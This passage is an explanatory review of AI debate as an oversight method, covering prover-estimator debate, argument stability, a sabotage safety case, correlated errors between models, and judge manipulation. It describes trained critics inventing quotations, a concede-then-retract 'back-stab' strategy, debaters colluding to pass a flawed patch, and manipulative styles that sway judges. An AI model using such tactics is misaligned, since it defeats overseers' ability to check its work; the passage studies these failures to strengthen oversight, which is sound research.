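4. The system works out what those probabilities imply about the larger claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. If there is a gap, Alice gains in proportion to it if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
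5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, the judge's own verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Each round multiplies the stakes by ρ, a number that whoever runs the debate sets in advance. In this protocol Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, whereas in older recursive protocols Bob has to find the error in Alice's argument.

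Suppose ρ is 4 and Alice splits her answer only once. The opening reward is then worth up to 1/16 of a point, the comparison up to 1/4, and the judge's final check up to 1. Alice defends a false answer with twenty subclaims, all of which would have to be true for the answer to be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0%. He also says that exactly one subclaim is false and is equally likely to be any of them, so each is 95% likely to be true.

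Alice gets no opening reward because Bob gave her answer a probability of zero. The comparison also earns her nothing, because Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply that her answer is false, as he said. In the final check, if she says that 95% is too low for the subclaim she picked, she gains 0.05 points nineteen times out of twenty and loses 0.95 points the other time, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 95% is too high, so Bob has beaten the argument without knowing where the error is.

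In this protocol, Bob never has to accept or reject a claim. When he can't find a flaw in one, he says "95%", and the judge doesn't treat the claim as settled.

### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can limit her gains in this way. On average over many questions, Alice must be unable to tell his probabilities apart from the true answers. To construct this Bob, the researchers start with one who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test that uses Alice's own abilities can detect a difference between his probabilities and the truth, they shift his probabilities to reduce it, and they show that a limited number of shifts is enough.

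The proof is difficult to apply in practice for two reasons. First, the size of the program Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the general method suits only arguments that split into a few parts at a time. Second, each shift requires the true answers, which nobody has, so although the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, training has to find him some other way.

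Against this Bob, Alice's average payoff can be only slightly higher than the share of questions she answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times she splits a claim. In the example, this product is 0.0625 points if she is always right and 0.05 if she is right 80% of the time. An honest Alice can secure at least 0.0625 whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her arguments are stable, a condition explained below. Honesty therefore gives Alice a higher average payoff, and developers can use that average to tell whether training has worked.

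The guarantee is weaker than the one for Li and colleagues' later protocol because it requires Alice to settle on a strategy first and Bob to adapt to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still be wrong about a few.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

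Now suppose that Alice is honest and all twenty of her subclaims are true. A deceptive Bob claims, as before, that exactly one is false and that he can't tell which. Alice picks any subclaim, says that 95% is too low, and gains 0.05 points when the judge confirms it. But if Bob had honestly agreed with everything, she would have received the opening reward of 0.0625. Bob loses less by lying, so Alice no longer gets the payoff the proof is meant to guarantee her.

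This happens because small doubts about each part add up to a complete rejection of the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an argument to be ρ-stable, which means that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most ε, his probability for the main claim is wrong by at most ρ × ε. When twenty subclaims all have to be true, an error of 5 percentage points in each can change the answer completely, so the argument is stable only for a ρ of 20 or more.

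Their example of a more robust argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Bob has to reject a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, as with the published papers in Li and colleagues' example. If he spreads his doubt evenly over them, he has to say each is only 75% likely to be right. Alice can then pick one and gain 0.25 points, four times what she would get if Bob were honest. This argument is stable for a ρ of 4.

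The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the others). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each subclaim. The revised paper, dated July 2026, lists them as co-authors.

If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects Alice's answer even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since Alice still doesn't benefit from giving false answers. But it solves only half of the original problem, because Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell long, fragile, honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and prover-estimator debate rejects both.

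How much this matters depends on the subject. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in a language a computer can check, such as Lean. They would use their own protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For the calendar patch, Alice would have to offer enough tests to show that the patch probably works even if Bob doubts several of them. Likewise, a judge can tolerate a few false agreed facts only if the verdict would hold without them.

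### Can another protocol rescue fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues make the stability requirement an explicit rule. Alice labels each subclaim true or false, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors. If he is right, she loses immediately. For example, if Alice says 50 out of 99 papers support her, one misdescribed paper would reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. A two-thirds majority would be acceptable, and Bob would then challenge one paper at random as before.

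This method can greatly reduce the amount of checking. If each claim rests on 99 papers and the argument is three levels deep, a full check would cover 99^3, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom. With a ρ of 4 at each level, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 64 (4^3) runs on average. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false.

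The 1,024-claim argument allows no such saving. Each claim splits into two that must both be true, so ρ is 2, and ten levels give 2^10, the full 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking a human questions and seeing the answers. To be right at least 90% of the time about an argument of this shape, the judge would need about 820 human judgements, even with an honest Bob helping and the whole argument visible.

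The proof leaves open two ways to avoid the problem. A protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since she is also bounded, or it might use some knowledge of how human judgement works. Complexity theorists have gained a lot by examining the code of the program that does the checking, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work for people, since it would amount to reading the code behind a human's judgement.

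### A safety case that needs the protocol

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues depends on solving this problem. They imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research and wants to show that the agent won't sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The argument for safety has four parts.

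1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of mistakes low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that share of mistakes.

Obfuscated arguments would break the second part, because a debater could then win with false answers at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues list the absence of such arguments as a key assumption. They wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, before Brown-Cohen and colleagues had published that protocol. They say the structure should also work with other protocols, so a company could use Li and colleagues' version instead.

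Both protocols need stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues point out that when stability fails, the company gets no answer instead of a false one, but that the method isn't very useful if this happens for a large fraction of questions. Their example questions for the agent are how to design an experiment and which rule software should use for storing data. Nobody has measured how often such questions have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

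### The first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used small models, with one to eight billion parameters, and questions about long passages of text. After every batch of debates they trained the estimator to give more accurate probabilities, and after every fifth batch they trained the prover to earn more reward. Larger models with access to the passages acted as the judge.

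Neither debater learned much. In the run with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because a game can have an honest equilibrium that this kind of training doesn't reach. They are right that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, but their experiment is weak evidence that it can't. The trained prover behaved much like the original model, so it's hard to tell from these runs where longer or better training would lead. The models were also very small, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days on the hardware available.

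The experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments either. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws or measure whether the prover created any. They also trained the estimator on the judge's verdict for each subclaim, which requires that the judge can tell which subclaims are true. With an obfuscated argument, the judge would have to find a flaw that both debaters had missed. Guan and Hou suggest testing deep arguments with hidden flaws once the basic training works.

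## What if both debaters are wrong, or agree too readily?

Prover-estimator debate helps when Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false but can't find the flaw. But Bob may not know that anything is wrong. Suppose Alice says that the calendar patch is right to accept 29 February 2100. That date won't exist, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If Bob makes the same mistake, he accepts her claim, and the judge gets a false agreed fact even though both debaters are honest, so assuming that at least one is honest doesn't prevent the error.

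Debaters are likely to share mistakes because they are often the same model. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice and Bob were copies of one model that differed only in their prompts and roles. If that model is wrong about leap years, Bob's agreement adds little evidence for Alice's claim.

### What a second opinion adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term "false agreement" for cases where two models accept the same false claim. Suppose Alice wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and Bob wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, they both accept 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, of false claims. If Alice makes every mistake that Bob makes, they both accept 5%. In general,

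false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 - p₁)p₂(1 - p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are unrelated.

The table applies this to 1,000 false claims and 1,000 true ones, assuming that both debaters accept all the true ones.

| Relation between the errors | False claims both accept | Share of agreed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
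| Unrelated | 5 | 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 25 | 2.4% |
| Alice makes all of Bob's mistakes | 50 | 4.8% |

If a verdict depends on twenty agreed claims, each equally likely to be false, the chance that all twenty are true is about 90% when Alice's and Bob's errors are unrelated. The chance is only about 38% if Alice makes all of Bob's mistakes, and the judge would then learn just as much by asking Bob alone.

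### How often do models share mistakes?

A single model can be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed questions that models had answered 50 times each. In one set of results on difficult science questions, the answers mostly agreed in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got an exam question wrong. Pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Random choice is an imperfect baseline because some wrong answers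 are more tempting than others, but a tempting wrong answer could easily fool both debaters.

More capable models seem more likely to make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so their similarity measure counts only agreement beyond the level expected by chance. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

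An AI judge may also share the debaters' mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%.

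More recent studies find the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three leading developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including the strongest public ones of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, though faulty answer keys could account for some of those failures.

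Shared errors make unanimity much less informative. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. People also disagree about many of these questions, so that estimate may be too pessimistic for plain matters of fact.

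Gorbett and colleagues come closest to measuring how often an opponent would object to a sincere mistake, although their models were not debating. They tested pairs drawn from 15 models on claims from five datasets. They read the models' answers and also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair rejected only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted.

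If an opponent challenges 40% of false claims and no true ones, its silence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1/(1 - 0.4), or about 1.7. This raises a claim with a 50% chance of being true to only about 63%. A real debater could do better than the models Gorbett and colleagues tested, which had no time to reason and no reward for finding errors. Because he is trying to win, Bob may also attack a claim he believes and discover that it is false. But two copies of the same model might do worse than two different models.

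### Giving way to a wrong partner

Debaters may also agree because one of them gives in. Most of the evidence on this comes from multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own to try to make the group more accurate. Unlike debaters in AI debate, these models aren't trying to win, so the studies are mainly useful for showing how models tend to behave before anyone trains them to argue against each other.

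In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasoning. The models were unanimous in 39.5% of cases at first and 95.2% after one round, but their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Before the models saw each other's verdicts, at least one had dissented on about two thirds of the group's errors.

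Persuasion explains little of this rise in unanimity. About 80% of it still occurred when Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them anything from the others. Showing them the others' verdicts without the reasoning produced about 92% of it. The round-by-round figures cover 291 of the original 600 cases, and these comparisons cover 280, because Shu dropped cases in which the software couldn't read a model's answer. The models had disagreed more in the missing cases, so we can't be sure that the collapse of disagreement would have been as complete there.

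A judge can reduce this problem by asking each debater about a claim separately, before either sees the other's answer. Agreement that appears only after the debaters have read each other's arguments deserves less weight.

Debaters are often right to give way, though. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran 6,925 debates among three copies of the same model. In 253 of them, a majority that started out right ended up wrong. Keeping the first answers would have prevented 251 of these losses, but it would also have prevented 804 cases where a wrong majority became right. They also found that reasoning models ended up with more correct answers after debating than after revising their work privately. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports the opposite for unguided debate among copies of a model, so discussion doesn't reliably help or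 hurt.

Small models seem especially prone to abandoning correct answers. In one set of debates in *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model evaluated answers to problems. When the copies disagreed at first, the correct one changed its verdict in response to wrong arguments in 35–40% of cases. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that models with a stronger tendency to agree for the sake of agreeing also abandoned correct answers more often (the correlation was 0.90). In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling models that correct answers would be rewarded did not make them abandon fewer correct answers. But training with a real reward has a much stronger effect than describing one in a prompt.

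### What training does to concessions

David Africa noted that adversarial debaters can also agree too readily at first. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, he warns that this is hard to fix, because training a model to act like an aggressive debater could make it aggressive in other settings or teach it to exploit the judge.

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Bob, conceded often at first but rarely later because of how he was rewarded. The judge votes eight times on each of Alice's solutions, and each debater's score is their share of the votes. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25. Bob gets nothing if he concedes and the judge believes him, but he gets 0.125 points if he attacks a correct solution and wins a single vote. Attacking therefore earns him more even when he knows that Alice is right. Ethan Elasky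 was describing the same problem when he remarked that concessions make no sense in this format without a reward for them.

After training, Bob behaved the same way whether his prompt told him to be honest or to make the strongest case against Alice. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With a weaker judge, Bob often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often Bob conceded at each stage, so the evidence for the change is their reading of the transcripts.

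Training with this critic still raised Alice's peak accuracy to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training her without a critic and rewarding her for matching the known answers. In their post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues explain that they keep only Alice's solution after training. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and say that the protocol is still working correctly if he lies. A debate can therefore train Alice well even if Bob's statements are poor evidence.

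Bob's silence about a step is also poor evidence in this design. Kenton and colleagues limited him to 50 to 150 words because, in early experiments without a limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. If a solution has thirty steps, he may have room to attack only one or two of them.

The experiment that produced the "back-stab strategy" used similar rewards. A model with 30 billion parameters played both sides, and the judge had 8 billion. In the longer version, where the critic spoke twice, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps. A stronger judge's verdicts got worse more slowly. Kenton and colleagues point out that those debaters could already solve most of the problems before training, and that the experimenters had limited their reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The two experiments gave different results on whether debate protects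 the judge, but the judge couldn't rely on the trained critic's agreement in either, because the critic stopped conceding in one and learned to concede and then take it back in the other.

### Can the debaters collude?

Debaters might also agree because they are colluding to mislead the judge. Opposed rewards discourage this. If Alice gets r points and Bob gets 1 - r, the total is always one point, so no deal can make both better off.

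Suppose Alice tells a lie that will win her the debate unless Bob exposes it, in which case he wins. If he stays silent, he gives up a whole point. Alice could promise to return the favour in the next debate, but if they are evenly matched, each would expect to win one of the two debates without a deal, and either could do better by breaking it. Training should discourage such deals, since it tries several replies from Bob at the same stage of a debate and reinforces the ones that score best.

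This argument depends on the rewards adding up to a fixed total. Under Barnes and Christiano's recursion payments, for instance, a debater gives up points to pursue a dispute. If the opponent doesn't receive those points, the pair loses 0.2 points over ten disputes at 0.02 points each. When the disputes wouldn't change who wins, the debaters do better on average by dropping all ten, and the judge sees ten unchallenged claims.

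The argument also fails if the debaters have a goal that matters more to them than winning. If a model's goal were to get a flawed patch to users, Bob could accept the patch even though he would lose the debate. Two copies of the model might be able to collude without communicating, because each could predict what the other would do. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned AI systems could easily collude. They hope to start with models that don't collude and train them so that any small move towards collusion isn't rewarded. This might not work on a model that was already colluding when training began.

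Opposed rewards don't solve the problem of shared mistakes either. They give Bob a reason to look for errors in Alice's work, but he may be unable to recognise an error he would have made himself.

### Would different models help?

One remedy is to pair models from different developers, but Gorbett and colleagues found that this made less difference than one might expect. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, while false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly across families, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

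The formula for false agreement shows why the gain is small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate opponent from the same family could therefore be better than a less accurate one from another family.

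Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A weaker partner can also lower accuracy. In *SLMJury*, the best debate team of different small models was right 84.5% of the time, while its strongest member alone was right 87.8% of the time.

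Developers usually can't train a competitor's model, so an outside critic would probably have to stay fixed while Alice learned. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, however, found that a fixed critic was about as useful as one that improved alongside the proposer. That study only imitated training, which may explain why the results differ.

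### Paying for accurate concessions

Another remedy is to change the rewards so that Bob gains by admitting that Alice is right. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but this worked no better than having no critic.

They also tried basing Bob's reward on the known answers to problems, with an Alice who was no longer being trained. When they rewarded him for correctly classifying her solutions, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or stubborn. These results suggest that a trained Bob often refuses to concede because conceding isn't rewarded, not because he can't tell that Alice is right.

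Developers won't know most of the answers in real use, but they could check a few concessions. Suppose Bob gets 1 point for winning, and his attacks succeed 20% of the time even when Alice is right. He should concede only if he expects to gain more than 0.2 points by doing so. If developers check 5% of his concessions, they could give him 5 points for each true one they find and deduct 5 for each false one. When Bob is 95% sure that Alice is right, he can expect 0.05 × (0.95 × 5 - 0.05 × 5), or about 0.23 points, from conceding, which is slightly better than attacking. When he is only 50% sure, he can expect 0 points from conceding, so he should attack.

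The bonus for a true concession has to be large because checks are rare. It also means that the debaters' rewards no longer add up to a fixed total, because when Bob makes a true concession, Alice wins the debate and Bob may get the bonus. If the checkers can be fooled, the debaters have a reason to collude, since both gain from a falsehood that the checkers will accept.

### Auditing agreed claims

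Developers could also check a random sample of agreed claims to help the judge decide how far to trust agreement. If they check 300 and find no false ones, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such claims are false. They would have to repeat the audit as training changed the debaters. The result would apply only to the kinds of claims auditors can settle, and the debaters may be more likely to share errors on harder ones.

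Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that takes less effort and can find some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. They show two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the test can't detect the mistake.

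After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It catches fewer when a model has been trained to be consistent, even if the model is still wrong. A deceptive debater could also avoid detection by rejecting the opposite of each claim it accepts. The test therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and passing it doesn't show that an agreed claim is true.

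Developers who have some labelled examples can use them to decide which agreed claims to check first. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity to pick out false agreed claims. On the kind of material it was trained on, it ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time. Among the tenth of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. On unfamiliar datasets, it ranked the false claim as more suspicious only about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Developers would therefore need labelled examples from the kind of work they wanted to audit.

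## Can a judge be misled when every agreed fact is true?

Auditors could check 300 agreed claims, find them all true, and still discover that the judge keeps picking wrong answers, because a true fact can have little bearing on the question.

For example, Alice and Bob may agree that nobody has reported the calendar crash since the patch came out in March. Few people plan anything for 29 February that far ahead, so there would probably be no reports even if the patch did nothing. To weigh this fact, the judge has to compare how likely it would be if the patch worked with how likely it would be if the patch didn't. If those probabilities are 99% and 97%, the fact multiplies the odds that the patch works by 99/97, or about 1.02. Ten independent facts like this would raise a 50% probability to only about 55%, but a judge who simply counted them in Alice's favour might be far more confident than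 that.

Neither the rule that agreed claims are true nor cross-examination helps with this step. Cross-examination exposes shifting meanings, but here both debaters mean the same thing by every sentence.

### What a true concession can buy

Suppose the patch stops the crash by saving every appointment for 29 February on 1 March instead. Alice, who defends the patch, readily concedes that the old program crashed in three places and that an early version of the patch missed one of them. Bob accepts that the final version doesn't crash in any of them. All of this is true, but the debate is now about crashes, and Alice wins on that question even though users still can't make an appointment for 29 February.

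A debater can also win trust by making concessions. Suppose the judge is initially 50% sure that Alice is honest, and thinks an honest debater would admit a minor fault 90% of the time and a deceptive one only 30% of the time. Alice admits that the code has no comments and that its variable names are confusing. If the judge treats these admissions as independent signs of honesty, its confidence that she is honest rises to 90%. But the admissions don't weaken her case, because neither fault affects the bug. Training could teach a deceptive debater to make such admissions as often as an honest one would, and the judge should then ignore them. The critic that learned to agree with a solution before denouncing it may have gained credibility this way, though it also had the advantage of speaking last.

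### Feature debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of debate in which neither debater lies. In this model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and both debaters know all the values.

1. Each debater answers a question about the world with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a patch works.
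2. The debaters take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time, until each has had N turns.
3. The judge, who started with accurate probabilities for the features, updates correctly on everything revealed.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, and the margin sets the score.

Kovařík and Carey leave out lying because the judge can check one feature, so a debater would lose if the opponent pointed out a lie. They prove that when each debater can reveal N features, the right answer wins if it depends on no more than N, since either debater can then reveal them all. If it depends on even one more, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible.

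Their simplest example is a question whose answer is yes only if K features all have the value 1. In the calendar case, suppose the program handles dates in ten places and the patch works only if all ten are right. All ten are right, but the judge thinks each has an independent 50% chance of being right. Honest Alice has to show all ten, while Bob, who says the patch doesn't work, can spend his turns on irrelevant true facts, such as the colour of the buttons. If Alice has six turns and shows one place in each, four remain unseen, and the judge gives the patch a (1/2)^4 chance of working, or about 6%.

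Training would make this worse, because each debater's best strategy is to give whatever answer the judge will end up believing. Both would learn to answer 6%, and the judge would see two opponents agree on a figure that both know is wrong.

The judge in this model treats the revealed facts as if nobody had chosen them. A judge who thought about Bob's aims would do better. If any of the ten places were faulty, Bob could show it and win in a single turn, so his failure to do so is evidence for Alice. The table compares the two judges, assuming that Bob would find and show an existing fault 90% of the time.

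| Places Alice has time to show | Belief that the patch works, ignoring Bob's silence | Belief that the patch works, counting Bob's silence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 6 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 25% | 77% |
| 9 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If Bob would expose a fault 99% of the time, the judge's belief after six turns would be 87%. So although the inference from silence can let false claims into the evidence base, it also protects an honest debater who doesn't have time to present all the true facts.

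Silence is harder to interpret when each new fact reverses the answer. Suppose leap-day support is initially off, and each of ten settings files can flip it on or off. The judge thinks each file has a 1% chance of containing a flip, which makes the chance that support is on about 9%. That chance rises to 92% when one debater reveals a flip, then falls to 7% when the other reveals a second. The judge is confident every time and may side with whoever spoke last. Bob may stay silent about a flip because he expects Alice to reveal the next one.

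A debater can also use true facts to waste an opponent's turns. Bob might point out that the patch calls a function known to corrupt dates. Alice can answer that the project uses a newer version of the function, which works. If a full answer takes her three facts, two such objections use up all six of her turns.

A short debate can favour the wrong side even when every fact is a separate piece of evidence for one side or the other. Suppose twenty facts support the right answer, each doubling its odds, and three support the wrong answer, each multiplying its odds by eight. Starting from even odds, a judge who saw all 23 facts would favour the right answer by 2,048 to 1. If each debater could present only three, the judge would favour the wrong answer by 64 to 1. Kovařík and Carey show that a judge can sometimes detect this problem. If the debaters present their best evidence first and the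 judge knows how many facts there are, the judge can calculate how far the remaining facts might shift the odds.

### When do opposed parties bring out the truth?

Economists have studied a similar question. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between lobbyists, sellers and others who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. The parties they consider provide verifiable information, so the danger is what they leave out.

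They found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed about what matters, knows what the parties want and thinks strategically. For example, if a judge knew there were ten places to check, and Alice showed only six when she had time to show all ten, the judge would suspect the other four. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and strategic thinking. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competing parties and sophisticated scepticism about what they present.

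*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a result from Milgrom and Roberts: if there is always some party who wants the true state of affairs known, all the information is revealed. AI debate seems to meet this condition because one debater's gain is the other's loss. When two debaters defend opposite answers, the one with the right answer usually wants the judge to know the facts. This no longer holds if both debaters give the same wrong answer, as they would learn to do in the feature debate.

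A debater may also want the facts known but be unable to get them across. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model assumes that providing information uses no resources and that nobody can drown out an opponent with useless messages. Neither assumption holds for a debater who has only 250 characters and faces an opponent who raises distractions. The debater with the right answer may not even know the decisive fact.

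Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition can reduce how much information comes out. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug's chance of working well is above 50%. If neither company reveals which patients its drug suits, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal it, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so neither reveals it. The problem disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug. AI debaters are in this position because they can expose flaws in each other's answers.

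In general, competition cannot leave the judge with less information than collusion would if each party alone could provide as much information as all the parties together. Kovařík and Carey's result for short questions has the same basis, since one debater can reveal everything that matters. The condition fails with ten relevant features and six turns each, because the two debaters could reveal all ten together but neither could alone.

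A judge can also reach the correct verdict without having a fair picture of the facts. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater truthfully shows that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance is to blame.

### Persuasion without invented facts

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk to GPT-4o, now an old model, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study, they also told the model to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points (95% interval 2.51 to 6.58). An automated fact-checker still rated 5.9% of the model's claims in that study as false, so truthful claims may not account for the whole rise. The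 model also had no opponent to supply what it left out.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two AI debaters argue about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each debater first set out facts that suited its side, then made its accusation, and finally replied to the other. The researchers told both debaters to stick to the facts of the story but let them interpret those facts differently.

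The researchers then had the AI rewrite one side's accusation and reply in a manipulative style. One style exploited anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first. The others used extra length, logical fallacies or impressive jargon. Each story had one unaltered debate and two versions of each style for each side, making 68 debates in total. Each of 369 participants read one debate without having read the story, then chose which suspect they thought was guilty.

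The manipulative styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time by using such a style. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself, so we can't tell from this study which styles work.

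A shift of this size could matter in training. The argument that training favours honesty requires judges to prefer an honest debater more than half the time. If an honest debater normally wins 55% of debates, a shift of 8.6 points would reduce that to about 46%. The honest debater could also write longer arguments, but couldn't honestly use a fallacy.

The figure probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt at manipulation. Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six AI judges, kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated it otherwise. However, training would also select whatever works on the judge, so the figure may be a reasonable guide to what a trained debater could do. The opponent was at an unusual disadvantage. The researchers left its speeches unchanged, so it was still answering the original version and couldn't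 point out a fallacy that the rewriting had added.

The study provides only indirect evidence about agreed facts. The debaters didn't make formal concessions, and nobody told participants to treat shared claims as settled. The opening speeches, in which the debaters chose which facts to present, were the same in every version of a story. The experiment therefore measured how a debater's way of arguing from the facts affects the verdict, but not whether choosing misleading facts does. It does show that two debaters who work from the same story, and are told not to invent anything, can still change the verdict by changing their style.

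Noticing the manipulation may help judges resist it. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using it, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But more careful readers may be better at both noticing evidence and solving mysteries, so this doesn't prove that directing a judge's attention to evidence would help.

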